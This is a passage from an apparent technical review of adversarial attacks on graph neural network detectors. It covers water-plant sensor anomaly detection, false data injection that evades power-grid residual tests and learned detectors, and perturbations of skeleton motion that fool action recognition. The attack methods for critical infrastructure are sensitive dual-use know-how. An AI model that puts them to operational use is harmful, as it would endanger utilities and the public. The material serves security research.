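2. **Find influential sensors.** GAFExplainer, a neural network built to explain the outputs of GNNs, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the surrogate's verdict on the target. It learns a weight for every edge, and the attacker keeps the sensors at the ends of the most important ones.
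3. **Cut the list to the budget.** If too many sensors remain, the attacker keeps the B sensors with the highest eigenvector centrality.
4. **Compute the false readings.** PGD takes ten steps of 0.01 to make the surrogate's verdict on the target more wrong.

A sensor has high eigenvector centrality when its neighbours are also central. The scores form a list c that satisfies Ac = λc, where A is the adjacency matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. On the line of five road sensors, the scores are in the ratio 1 : 1.7 : 2 : 1.7 : 1. Sensors 2, 3 and 4 each have two neighbours, but sensor 3 scores highest because both of its neighbours are well connected.

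In an example from SWaT, BETA targets the level sensor LIT-101 by altering a flow sensor and a chemical analyser. The detector then misses real anomalies at LIT-101 and reports false ones.

### Results on three sensor networks

Xaviar and Ardakanian attacked GDN and a newer version called TopoGDN. *Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection based on Enhancing Graph Attention Networks* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) made two main additions to GDN. TopoGDN first runs convolutions over two, three, five and seven readings to pick up patterns of different lengths. It also removes sensors from the graph step by step and summarizes the graph's shape by recording which clusters and loops persist. It turns forecast errors into alarms much as GDN does.

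Besides SWaT and WADI, the tests used SJVAir, which contains hourly readings of fine-particle pollution from 41 sensors in Fresno, California. Xaviar and Ardakanian created its anomalies by adding bursts of random noise that lasted about seven hours on average.

The table shows F1-scores. In the random attack, five randomly chosen sensors report random values. Nettack is an older attack on GNNs that classify nodes, and here it can change only sensor readings.

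| Detector and dataset | No attack | Random | Nettack | BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SJVAir | 0.979 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.279 |
| GDN, SWaT | 0.852 | 0.574 | 0.544 | 0.376 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.790 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.453 |
| TopoGDN, SJVAir | 0.848 | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.553 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.877 | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.439 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.905 | 0.803 | 0.773 | 0.556 |

Xaviar and Ardakanian report that GDN's F1-score fell by an average of 50.45%, by which they mean percentage points. Relative to its original value, the score fell by 57%. TopoGDN's score fell by an average of 36 percentage points. The paper's conclusion still gives a maximum of 39.16%, which also appears in the abstract of an earlier version.

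A quarter of the SJVAir test data is anomalous, so a detector that raised an alarm at every time step would have an F1-score of 0.40. If the targets had the same share of anomalies, GDN scored lower than that under attack. Such a detector would score only 0.21 on SWaT and 0.11 on WADI, so the attacked detectors still provided some useful information on those datasets.

The random attack draws values from a sensor's full range, while BETA can move each reading by only 0.1. BETA still does more damage, which is strong evidence that its calculation works. But the random attack alone accounts for 88% of GDN's fall on SJVAir, 74% on WADI and 58% on SWaT. Five badly broken sensors could apparently disrupt GDN almost as much as an attacker. TopoGDN is much less sensitive to random values, which account for 17% to 29% of its fall. A test with random noise of at most 0.1 at the sensors BETA selects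 would have isolated the effect of computing the changes, as a similar test did for traffic forecasts.

### One to six controlled sensors

Xaviar and Ardakanian also varied the budget and measured fractional target accuracy, their term for the share of targets that the detector still classifies correctly. The table shows the results for GDN.

| Dataset | No attack | One sensor | Six sensors | No limit on sensors |
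|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJVAir | 86% | 50% | 25% | 23% |
| SWaT | 84% | 68% | 38% | 28% |
| WADI | 90% | 88% | 62% | – |

A single false sensor did serious damage on SJVAir but almost none on WADI, possibly because WADI has about three times as many sensors and each false reading has less effect. On SJVAir, six false sensors were nearly as effective as an unlimited number. TopoGDN generally withstood the attack better, and limiting the number of false sensors weakened the attack by a relatively large amount, so an attacker would probably need more of them to fool it reliably.

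A University of M'sila thesis, *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment of GNN-Based Anomaly Detection in Smart Home Environments*, extends the comparison to household devices by testing GDN and MTAD-GAT on the IoT Garage dataset with random, query-based, explanation-guided and gradient-based attacks. Limited changes to the readings degraded detection significantly, and larger changes generally did more harm. The two detectors differed in robustness, which the thesis attributes partly to how each models the links between devices.

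### What the attacker needs to know

BETA's attacker controls few sensors but needs the current readings of every sensor to compute the changes. Xaviar and Ardakanian suggest intercepting the data on their way to the central computer and slightly delaying transmissions from the controlled sensors, so that the other sensors' readings arrive first. This assumes an attacker who can intercept every link in a plant and has therefore already defeated much of its security.

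The attacker also knows the learned graph. A map of roads or pipes may be public, but GDN computes its graph from its embeddings, and the graph exists only inside the trained model. An attacker probably couldn't obtain it without also learning the weights or the architecture.

The algorithm takes the target's true label as an input, so the attacker must know whether the target's reading is really anomalous. That is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who caused the anomaly and wants to hide it, but less reasonable for one who wants the detector to be wrong all the time. GAFExplainer also takes the current readings as input, so the sensors it chooses could change from one window to the next. The gradient ranking of traffic sensors has the same practical problem.

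Some of the false readings may also be impossible. Half the nodes in SWaT are actuators, many of which report only a few fixed states. A pump that reports 1 for off and 2 for on can't plausibly report 1.1, so a simple check would reject that value.

### What the scores measure

GDN, as Deng and Hooi designed it, raises an alarm if any sensor has a high score. Xaviar and Ardakanian drop this step and classify only the target sensor. PGD is therefore optimized only to change the target's classification, and nothing in its objective prevents the false readings from raising other sensors' scores, as happened with the valve in WADI. An attack that counts as a success because it hides an anomaly at the target could still set off the plant-wide alarm. The results of Shi and colleagues are better evidence of whether an attack can avoid that alarm, because they had to lower the highest score in the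 whole plant, although they were free to alter the sensors responsible for it.

Judging single sensors also makes the scores without an attack hard to compare with those in other papers. On WADI, GDN scores 0.790 in Xaviar and Ardakanian's tests, but 0.57 in the original paper and 0.56 in a separate test by Shi and colleagues. The difference is larger for TopoGDN, which scores 0.905 in Xaviar and Ardakanian's tests, while Liu, Hao and colleagues reported 0.51. The labels that Deng and Hooi used for SWaT and WADI mark whole time steps as anomalous, not individual sensors, so the scores for a single target sensor depend on how the tester assigns those labels to it.

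The published algorithm also appears to contain an error. It multiplies the table of readings by a mask that is 1 for the sensors the attacker controls and 0 for the rest, which would set every other sensor's readings to zero, including the target's. The mask should apply to the changes instead. This is probably a slip in notation, because the threat model explicitly rules out changing the target. But if the code has the same error, the results would greatly overstate the damage.

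Xaviar and Ardakanian's results don't fully support their conclusion that protecting the target is "entirely ineffective" if related sensors remain open to attack. They never attacked the target directly, so they can't tell how much more damage an attacker could do without the protection. On WADI, an attacker with access to only one other sensor achieved very little.

### Why the choice of sensors matters more in these attacks

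To test how much BETA gains from choosing its sensors well, Xaviar and Ardakanian kept PGD but selected the sensors with simpler heuristics instead of GAFExplainer. In another test, they kept GAFExplainer's sensors but computed the changes with Nettack instead of PGD. The table shows how many more percentage points the full attack took off target accuracy than each of these versions did.

| Detector and dataset | Gain from choosing sensors with GAFExplainer | Gain from using PGD instead of Nettack |
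|---|---|---|
| GDN, SJVAir | 31 | 8 |
| GDN, SWaT | 12 | 1 |
| GDN, WADI | 7 | 4 |
| TopoGDN, SJVAir | 20 | 13 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 8 | 1 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 17 | 6 |

The choice of sensors mattered more in all six cases. The ranking is the same by F1-score, but the two gains are nearly equal for GDN on the two water datasets.

The evidence for eigenvector centrality in particular is weaker. With six sensors on SJVAir, target accuracy was 20.1% when the attacker used eigenvector centrality to shorten the list and 20.5% when the attacker used the average number of edges at a sensor's neighbours. This 0.4-point difference means little, because Xaviar and Ardakanian report 25.4% elsewhere for the same attack with the same budget. GAFExplainer made a bigger difference, since target accuracy was 37.3% when the attacker used centrality without it.

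In direct attacks on traffic forecasts, by contrast, attacking randomly chosen sensors often did nearly as much damage as attacking carefully ranked ones. The share of sensors attacked doesn't explain the difference, since it was about 10% in both SWaT (five of 51) and the Bay Area (32 of 325).

A likely explanation, which none of these studies tested, is that a false reading always affects the forecast for its own sensor. If that forecast counts towards the damage, almost any sensor is a good choice. If the attacker can't alter the target's readings, the false data have to reach it through the graph, and many sensors have little influence on it. With Deng and Hooi's settings, a sensor in SWaT has 15 neighbours among the other 50, so five sensors picked at random would include 1.5 neighbours on average and none in 15% of cases. In WADI, where a sensor has 30 neighbours among the other 126,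 five random sensors would include no neighbours in 25% of cases.

The attack on a single traffic sensor fits this explanation. The choice of location mattered a lot, and 199 of the 200 sensors whose errors counted were untouched. But location could also have mattered because the attack was limited to one sensor. To separate the two effects, researchers could attack the same detector through the same number of sensors, once with the target among them and once without it.

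## Simulated attacks on power-grid measurements

A detector for a water plant has to learn from data how the plant's sensors depend on each other. In a power grid, known physical laws determine many of these relationships, and operators check incoming readings against them. An attacker who falsifies grid measurements may therefore have to evade both this physical check and a neural network behind it. Several of the published attacks on both defences target neural networks that don't use a graph, but two preprints from 2026 attack graph-based detectors.

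### State estimation and the residual test

Grid engineers call the points where power lines meet buses. The state of a grid is the voltage at every bus, which has a magnitude and a phase angle (its timing relative to a reference bus). Differences in angle drive power along the lines. Control centres work out the state from meter readings, a step known as state estimation. In the simplified direct-current (DC) model, which deals only with the angles, the readings are

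z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown angles, H is a matrix determined by the layout and properties of the lines, and e is measurement error. Because there are more readings than unknowns, the control centre estimates the angles x̂ that best fit the readings. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values calculated from x̂. The usual test squares each meter's residual, divides it by the variance of that meter's error and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the test rejects the readings as bad data.

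Suppose two identical lines connect a bus to the rest of the grid, and the only unknown is the angle at that bus. Meters 1 and 2 measure the power leaving on each line, and meter 3 measures the total. In suitable units, H is (1, 1, 2), and if the meters are equally precise, the best estimate is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.02, a test that wrongly rejects 1% of normal readings has a threshold of 9.2. The table shows the effect of false data when there is no other error.

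| False data added to meters 1, 2 and 3 | Shift in the estimate | Residuals | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.017 | 0.083, −0.017, −0.033 | 20.8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.033 | 0.067, 0.067, −0.067 | 33.3 |

In the first row, the two line readings still add up to the total, so the test detects no error although the estimate has moved by 0.1. In the second row, meter 1's reading is inconsistent with the other two. The third row shows the value of protecting a single meter. If the attacker can't alter meter 3, any change to the other two leaves a residual, though a small one could stay below the threshold.

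The first row is an example of a general rule. If the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c and adds a = Hc to the readings, the best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as the residual before the attack, whatever the size of c, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. A large shift may still look implausible for other reasons, as a sudden drop in traffic speed does. *ConAML* (2020) credits Liu and others with proposing this false data injection attack in 2009.

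The attacker has to know the relevant part of H and control every meter for which Hc is not zero. These meters can all be in a small area of a large grid, because the flow on a line depends only on the angles at its two ends. The DC model simplifies real grids, which run on alternating current (AC). In an AC model, the readings follow a non-linear function h(x), and the attacker has to add h(x̌) − h(x̂) to move the estimate from x̂ to a false state x̌. Boyaci, Umunnakwe and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks*, warn that a control centre with an AC model can easily detect attacks built on the DC model.

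### Fooling the estimator and the detector at once

A false data injection attack fools the physical estimator and doesn't depend on a neural network, whereas an adversarial example fools a trained model and may produce readings that violate physical laws. The readings in the first row of the table pass the residual test, but a neural network trained on the usual load at that hour might still flag them. A PGD attack against the neural network alone might instead change the three readings by 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05, which would fail the residual test with a score of 14.6.

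An attacker facing both defences needs readings that keep the test score below the threshold and also lead the neural network to answer "normal". Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *LESSON*, meet the first condition by searching over states instead of readings. They add an extra change ζ to the intended shift c, so the false readings are

z′ = z + H(c + ζ)

Every choice of ζ passes the DC residual test, provided the original readings did. The attacker can adjust ζ step by step, within a range set in advance, to change the detector's output. The attacker has less freedom than in an ordinary adversarial attack because they can choose only one number per unknown angle. In the three-meter example, that is one number instead of three.

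Tian and colleagues attacked deep-learning detectors that locate false data in the grid. Their four versions of the attack differed in the error they had to cause and in what they had to make the detector report. On a standard test grid with 118 buses, all four succeeded every time. On grids with 14 and 30 buses, the hardest version succeeded in more than 60% of cases and most of the others in nearly all. The largest grid has 117 unknown angles and the smallest only 13, which may explain the difference. The attacks also succeeded less often as the original false injection grew, because hiding a larger injection usually takes a larger ζ.

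*ConAML* (constrained adversarial machine learning) also reports false readings that pass both a residual test and a learned detector, on a grid with 39 buses. These results matter for GNNs because the set of readings that pass the residual test doesn't depend on which detector is used with it. The results show that this set can be large enough to contain readings that fool a neural network, but not how often a GNN would be fooled, which depends on what the GNN has learned. Tian and colleagues also used the DC model throughout. They expect AC estimation to have similar flaws but left that for later work.

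### Graph-based detectors and their test attacks

Boyaci and colleagues built what they believed was the first GNN to detect false data injection. Its nodes are buses and its edges are power lines, and lines that conduct better have larger weights. The inputs for each bus are its active power, which does useful work, and its reactive power, which moves back and forth and supports the voltage. After three or four graph layers, a final layer combines the information from all buses into one probability that the readings are false.

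They simulated 9,600 time steps on three standard test grids, with loads that followed a 15-minute demand profile from Texas. The table compares the GNN with a convolutional neural network (CNN), the best of the other detectors they tried.

| Test grid | Attacks detected, GNN | False alarms, GNN | Attacks detected, CNN | False alarms, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 84.0% | 2.4% | 79.3% | 3.3% |
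| 118 buses | 90.6% | 1.2% | 86.3% | 4.9% |
| 300 buses | 96.5% | 0.7% | 92.1% | 3.3% |

With a check every 15 minutes, the GNN's false-alarm rate means about two false alarms a day on the smallest grid and two every three days on the largest. The GNN's reported rates don't quite match its reported F1-scores. A residual test that flagged every sample had F1-scores of 23% to 27%, which implies that 13% to 16% of the samples were attacks. At that share, the GNN's rates on the smallest grid would give an F1-score of about 85%, but Boyaci and colleagues report 90%.

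The test attacks were not adapted to the detector. The simulated attacker enters at a random bus, controls the meters around it, and looks for a false state x̌ that minimises

λ_z‖h(x̌) − h(x̂)‖ − λ_x‖x̌ − x̂‖

The first term keeps the false readings close to the true ones, and the second rewards a large error in the estimated state. The formula does not include the GNN. The same procedure also produced the attacks in the training data, so the GNN was trained on hundreds of similar examples. Boyaci and colleagues varied the two weights to simulate more cautious and more aggressive attackers. The cautious attacks were harder to detect, but each time the detectors were trained on attacks of the same kind. The detection rates therefore show that a GNN can detect the type of false data it was trained on, but they are little evidence of how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

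*Joint Detection and Localization of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues, 2021) describes a second GNN, which checks for attacks at each bus as well as across the whole grid. Its test data combine several published types of attack with the group's own. This makes the test more varied, but does not show how well the detector handles attacks aimed at it. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of graph methods for power systems, still lists adversarial robustness as an open challenge and calls for tests with adaptive attacks.

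Some researchers have begun to attack these detectors. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, in *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks*, consider attackers with different levels of knowledge about the grid. Aboelmagd, Traina and colleagues report that detectors, including graph-based ones, do significantly worse against such evasion attacks than against classic false data injection. Attackers could also target a detector's training data, a threat that Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023) address in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*.

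### A physics-guided attack on seven graph detectors

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026, preprint) provides the broadest comparison. It tests eight attacks against ten detectors, seven of them graph-based, on the 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand from a US grid operator. Only 87 buses have sensors, and the attacker controls 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of them. Three of the graph detectors also have a version that receives a physics check, a measure of how far the readings depart from the AC equations.

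The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed, averaged over the four levels of access. The attacker computes the gradient attack, which is similar to PGD, on a surrogate model. The graph diffusion network is unrelated to the Graph Deviation Network used in water plants.

| Detector | Random change | Gradient attack | Physics-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 90% | 90% | 87% |
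| The same, with physics check | 5% | 12% | 81% |
| Graph diffusion network | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| The same, with physics check | 4% | 5% | 75% |
| Graph transformer | 76% | 70% | 83% |
| The same, with physics check | 3% | 4% | 74% |

Islam and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of normal readings. A detector that ignored its input and raised alarms at random at that rate would miss 95% of attacks, so a miss rate of 90% is only slightly better than chance. But the gradient attack did no better than random changes against any of the three plain detectors, so its success there is not evidence of a specific weakness to adversarial attacks. The random attack multiplies all the readings it alters by a single factor drawn from a range around 1, so some of its changes are tiny. The plain detectors seem to miss small changes of any kind.

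The physics check detects both of these attacks because they change the power readings at a bus but leave the voltages and line flows unchanged. Islam and colleagues' physics-guided attack, PCGAN, avoids most of this mismatch. It uses past readings from the sensors the attacker controls to learn how active power varies with voltage angle and reactive power with voltage magnitude. One neural network then generates false readings that roughly follow these relationships, while another is trained to distinguish them from normal data. The attacker doesn't need a map of the grid or access to the detector.

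PCGAN evaded the ten detectors 84% of the time on average, even though all of them had trained on examples from every attack type, including PCGAN. It also passed the standard residual test in 83% of cases. An attacker has to get past both defences at once, but Islam and colleagues list the two rates separately. The rates imply that PCGAN got past both in between 68% and 83% of cases.

Using a graph made little difference by itself. PCGAN evaded a recurrent network without a graph 88% of the time, about as often as it evaded the graph convolutional network. The recurrent network did better against the gradient attack, missing 66% of attacks compared with 90% for the graph convolutional network. The physics check helped much more, but an attacker who imitated the physics still evaded detectors with this check about three-quarters of the time.

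Evading detection matters only if the false data also mislead the operator, so Islam and colleagues summed the absolute errors in estimated demand at all buses. Under PCGAN, the total was 22% of actual demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Most of these errors cancelled out across the grid, leaving an average surplus of about 15 megawatts and a shortfall of similar size. The operator would therefore have roughly the right total but be wrong about where people were using the power. Islam and colleagues did not simulate the operator's response, so the physical harm remains unknown.

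### Hiding damaged lines with a few false readings

In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack a different kind of detector, one that finds lines an attacker has cut or damaged. The detector combines three models, at least two of which use the graph. The attacker damages lines in one area, blocks all readings from that area, and falsifies up to nine readings at neighbouring buses by at most 25% each. The attacker intercepts the detector's past outputs and trains surrogate GNNs to imitate them, without ever querying the detector.

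The table shows the results for 1,000 test cases on each of two grids.

| Grid and attack | F1-score | Damaged lines missed | Intact lines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses, no false readings | 0.774 | 30% | 5% |
| 30 buses, random changes | 0.720 | 29% | 18% |
| 30 buses, computed changes | 0.517 | 44% | 50% |
| 118 buses, no false readings | 0.749 | 25% | 30% |
| 118 buses, random changes | 0.714 | 26% | 35% |
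| 118 buses, computed changes | 0.627 | 33% | 42% |

Random changes within the same limits account for 21% of the fall in F1-score on the smaller grid and 29% on the larger one, so calculating the changes clearly makes the attack stronger here. On the smaller grid, the attack mainly causes false alarms. Repair crews might have to check half of the intact lines in the area, up from one in twenty. On the larger grid, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of intact lines even without false readings, so its output was already of limited use.

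Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. When the attacker could alter nine readings, the attack did more damage on both grids than two methods that query the detector while computing the false readings. The transfer of attacks between traffic models also suggested that secrecy offers little protection.

The attack's effect depended heavily on which readings the attacker altered. On the smaller grid, an attacker who could alter up to three readings altered 2.7 on average and lowered the F1-score by 0.22. An attacker who picked readings at random but computed the changes in the same way altered 2.9 on average and lowered the score by only 0.06. The choice of sensors also mattered in BETA's attacks on anomaly detectors, where the attacker likewise could not alter the target's own readings.

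Ren and colleagues limit the number and size of the changes, but they don't require the false readings to satisfy the power-flow equations. In the DC model, the angles determine the power at every bus, so changing one power reading by 25% and nothing else creates a mismatch that a residual test might detect. However, a cut line makes the operator's H wrong, so there would be mismatches near the damage even if every reading were correct, and those caused by false readings might be hard to tell apart from these. Ren and colleagues suggest adding power-flow checks and authenticating readings from buses around a blocked area, but they did not test whether either would stop the attack.

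## Attacks on movement recognition, tested with human observers

Human movement has physical limits because bones keep their length and a hand cannot jump from one place to another. Researchers who attack movement recognition have built these limits into their attacks, and some have also asked people whether they could see the changes. Most studies of other sensors assume that a small change goes unnoticed.

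### From body joints to a graph

A motion-capture system or depth camera records the positions of a person's joints many times a second. NTU RGB+D (NTU) contains 56,880 clips of 60 actions, such as drinking or standing up, recorded with a Kinect depth camera. HDM05 is a smaller but cleaner motion-capture dataset with 2,337 clips of five people. Kinetics consists of YouTube videos, from which software estimates joint positions with many errors.

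The graph has one node for each joint in each frame. Bone edges connect neighbouring joints within a frame, and time edges connect each joint to itself in the next frame. A 60-frame clip with 25 joints has 1,500 nodes, 1,440 bone edges and 1,475 time edges.

The standard model is ST-GCN, which Yan, Xiong and Lin introduced in *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2018). Despite its name, it is not the STGCN used for traffic. *Actional-Structural Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2019) writes its graph convolution as

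H′ = Σₚ (Mₚ ∘ Âₚ) H Wₚ

The model sorts each joint's neighbours into groups p, for example by whether they are closer to the centre of the body. Âₚ contains the scaled edges to group p, Mₚ adjusts the strength of each edge, ∘ multiplies these two matrices entry by entry, and Wₚ is the group's weight matrix. Each layer then applies a convolution over nine frames. After nine layers, the model pools across all joints and frames to get 256 numbers, which it converts into a probability for each action.

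The model gives the whole skeleton a single label, so there is no separate target sensor. A false foot position can change the label of an arm movement.

### Why errors are easy to see

One frame of an NTU skeleton has only 75 numbers, three for each joint, while a photograph has many thousands of pixel values. If an attacker moves the wrist 2 cm farther from the elbow, a 25 cm forearm becomes 8% longer. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) rules out such changes in length with 24 constraints, one for each bone.

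Changes over time are just as noticeable. Suppose an attacker may move a joint by at most 1 cm in each frame. Shifting it 1 cm in the same direction in every frame leaves its acceleration unchanged, but shifting it 1 cm left and 1 cm right in alternate frames, which the limit also allows, changes its acceleration by 4 cm per frame squared and makes the joint visibly shake.

### Constraining bones and joints

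Liu, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, present what they call the first attack on these models. Their attacker knows the weights of ST-GCN and tries to make it output the action it considers least likely. Each round of the attack has three steps:

1. Move the joints in the direction that makes the false action more likely. The loss also penalises acceleration and poses that a second neural network, trained on the angles between bones, can tell from real ones.
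2. Clip any change larger than ε, as in PGD.
3. Starting from the root of the skeleton, restore each bone to its original length and move the rest of the limb along with it.

With an ε of 0.012, the attack succeeded for 99.3% of clips on Kinetics and at least 99.6% on NTU. With an ε of 0.004, the rates were 82.5% on Kinetics and 78% to 89% on NTU. Liu, Akhtar and Mian equate 0.02 with a twentieth of the average skeleton's height. For a person 1.7 m tall, the two limits are therefore about 5 cm and 1.7 cm. The third step comes after the clipping, so it can push a joint slightly past its limit.

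They also attacked one of four groups of joints at a time. Changes of up to 0.04, or 17 cm, succeeded for 60% to 93% of NTU clips. In one example, changes to the legs alone switched the predicted action from "cheer up" to "kicking". They argue that people pay little attention to the legs of someone who is cheering, but did not test this with observers.

To test whether the changes would still work when captured on camera, the researchers rendered 240 skeleton clips as realistic video and extracted the skeletons again with pose-estimation software. ST-GCN recognised 53.3% of the unaltered clips and 38.9% of the altered ones, so part of the attack's effect remained. The extraction itself reduced accuracy more than the attack did, from 88.3% on the original NTU skeletons to 53.3%.

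*Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (2021) takes the opposite approach and changes only the bone lengths, so the attacker has just about 30 numbers to adjust. Long bones near the base of the spine were effective targets. Loose clothing or a fake arm extension might distort the lengths a camera measures, without the attacker having to control the joints frame by frame.

### Matching the original's acceleration

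A penalty on acceleration suppresses shaking, but it also flattens movements that are naturally abrupt, such as jumps. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, penalise the difference from the original acceleration instead. Their attack, SMART, minimises

0.4 · L_class + 0.6 · [0.3 · (0.6 · D_position + 0.4 · D_acceleration) + 0.7 · D_bone]

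L_class falls as the classifier's prediction gets more wrong, and each D is a squared difference between the attacked and original motions. SMART has no fixed limit on how far a joint can move.

Wang and colleagues used the SMART attack against four graph models and one recurrent network on the HDM05 and NTU datasets and on MHAD, a motion-capture dataset with 11 actions. When any wrong label counted as a success, SMART succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases. When it had to produce a randomly chosen label, its average success rate was 80% on HDM05, 72% on MHAD and 90% on NTU. The largest changes tended to be at the joints that moved or accelerated fastest, so the models seem to depend heavily on those joints.

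### Attacks that see only the predicted label

BASAR, by Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, needs no gradients or probabilities. It starts from a different motion that the classifier already labels as something else and gradually makes it resemble the original:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original roughly the same.
2. Move towards the original, with a shorter step if the classifier's answer becomes correct again.
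3. Adjust the pose so that bone lengths match the original, joint angles stay within human limits and accelerations stay similar.
4. Repeat, for up to 500 rounds on HDM05 and 2,000 on NTU when any wrong label will do.

BASAR succeeded in 100% of cases on three models and three datasets, but this figure means little by itself because the search begins with a motion that is already misclassified. The result's closeness to the original matters more, and it varied. Physical validity also varied. On HDM05, 99.6% of the results for ST-GCN respected all bone and joint limits in every frame, compared with only 0.1% for MS-G3D, another graph model. On NTU, the shares were 4.7% and 0.9%. The claim by Diao, Shao and colleagues that such physically valid examples are "rather common" therefore holds for only some combinations of model and data.

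SGN, a model that also receives the type of each joint, required the largest changes on all three datasets. Diao, Shao and colleagues suspect that this extra information makes it more robust.

### Attacks on a model the attacker cannot query

The success of attacks computed on a surrogate model has varied widely with the target model and the dataset. Wang and colleagues found that, on the NTU dataset, examples computed on 2s-AGCN fooled three other models about 98% of the time but fooled MS-G3D only 3% of the time. Using the same method and surrogate, Diao, Shao and colleagues fooled SGN 98% of the time on NTU but 0.4% of the time on the HDM05 dataset.

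Liu, Akhtar and Mian reported that 88.4% of their examples transferred from ST-GCN to 2s-AGCN. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on the same pair of models in *TASAR* and found that 3.4% transferred. They used a slightly lower limit (0.01 instead of 0.012) and shortened the clips to 60 frames. It is unclear whether these differences explain such a large gap.

Diao, Wu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the surrogate's loss, which changes abruptly when the model's weights change slightly, so an attack can exploit quirks of that particular model. Their method, TASAR, adds small networks with varied weights to the surrogate and combines the gradients from all of them. It also accounts for how a change in one frame affects the next. Its attacks transferred in 35.5% of cases on average, compared with about 12% for SMART and 27% for the best method borrowed from image attacks.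 Keeping a model secret seems to protect it better here than in the traffic studies, at least against this type of attack.

Two newer attacks do not need a surrogate. *Bones of Contention* (2025) reports that replacing joints unrelated to the action can fool these models without any queries, although the changes are large.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, use a diffusion model, a network that generates natural motions by removing noise. They add noise to the original motion, compare how the model would remove the noise under the true label and under a false one, and use the difference to alter the motion. The attack does not query the classifiers it targets. On 100STYLE, a motion-capture dataset of 100 movement styles, it fooled four classifiers 97.5% of the time on average, compared with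 45.7% for TASAR.

But this comparison may favour the diffusion attack, which pulls the motion towards natural examples of another class. The published results don't include how far the joints moved. If the attack really changes a movement's style, the classifier's new label is not a mistake.

### What observers noticed

Two groups studied this problem directly with human observers. Wang and colleagues recruited 41 people aged 18 to 37, and Diao, Shao and colleagues recruited 50 aged 20 to 54. Both groups showed participants six-second videos of moving skeletons and asked the same kinds of questions.

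| Question | Wang and colleagues | Diao, Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which label fits this attacked motion, the true one or the classifier's wrong one? | 93% chose the true label | 80% chose the true label |
| Which of these two attacked motions looks more natural? | Observers preferred the full SMART loss to simpler versions | Observers preferred motions with the bone and joint adjustment |
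| Is the motion on the right a changed version of the original on the left? | 82% of attacked motions passed as unchanged | 90% of attacked motions passed as unchanged |

The answers to the first question depended on the model. For SGN, observers chose the true label 67% of the time. In the other third of cases, they agreed with the classifier, which suggests that the attack had changed the visible action.

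SMART generally moved the joints further than a version that penalised only changes in position, yet people found its motions more natural. This is direct evidence that the size of a change is a poor measure of how noticeable it is, which the traffic studies could support only by argument.

The third test is strict, because a real observer would not have the original for comparison. The 82% still needs some caution, because the HDM05 part of it, 80.83%, is identical to the figure Wang and colleagues list for 2s-AGCN alone. For the recurrent network, only 42% of SMART's motions passed. When Wang and colleagues tuned the attack by Liu, Akhtar and Mian to a similar success rate, 49% of its motions passed on 2s-AGCN, compared with 81% for SMART, but on ST-GCN the pass rate was 90% for both attacks.

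Screening the observers could also have raised the score. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 80% of the unaltered pairs as identical. This removes people who often report changes that aren't there, but someone who always answered "unchanged" would pass and count every attack as invisible.

Both groups left NTU motions out of their studies with human observers because the recordings are already jittery. In a preliminary test, Diao, Shao and colleagues found that people struggled to tell whether such noisy motions had been attacked. Attacks might therefore be easier to hide in ordinary depth-camera data than in the clean data these studies used.

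Chang and colleagues asked volunteers to pick out the attacked motions from a mixed batch. They report that motions altered by their own attack were the hardest to spot, but they do not state the number of volunteers. They also did not ask volunteers which action or style a motion showed, so the study cannot show whether the true label still applied.

### Human eyes and unwatched sensors

The skeleton studies tested whether human observers notice the attacks, which the traffic studies did not do. Traffic researchers could run a similar test by showing engineers real and altered speed charts.

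A test with human observers is not useful for a sensor whose readings no person watches, because it cannot show whether an attack would get past the operator's own checks, such as the residual test in a power grid. People are unusually good at judging human movement, but a water plant or power grid relies mainly on software to check its readings. Software can detect changes that people miss. For example, BASAR changed bone lengths on NTU by an average of 5% to 11%, depending on the model, and a program could measure this directly if it allowed for the errors in Kinect data. But if nobody has programmed the relevant check, software can also miss a change that any person would notice.

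### Defences for movement recognition

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, often lowers accuracy on normal data. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), a longer version of the BASAR paper, claims that its form of adversarial training generally improves both accuracy and robustness. *QCLR* (2026) proposes giving models that learn from unlabelled motions a module based on quantisation, which restricts values to a fixed set.

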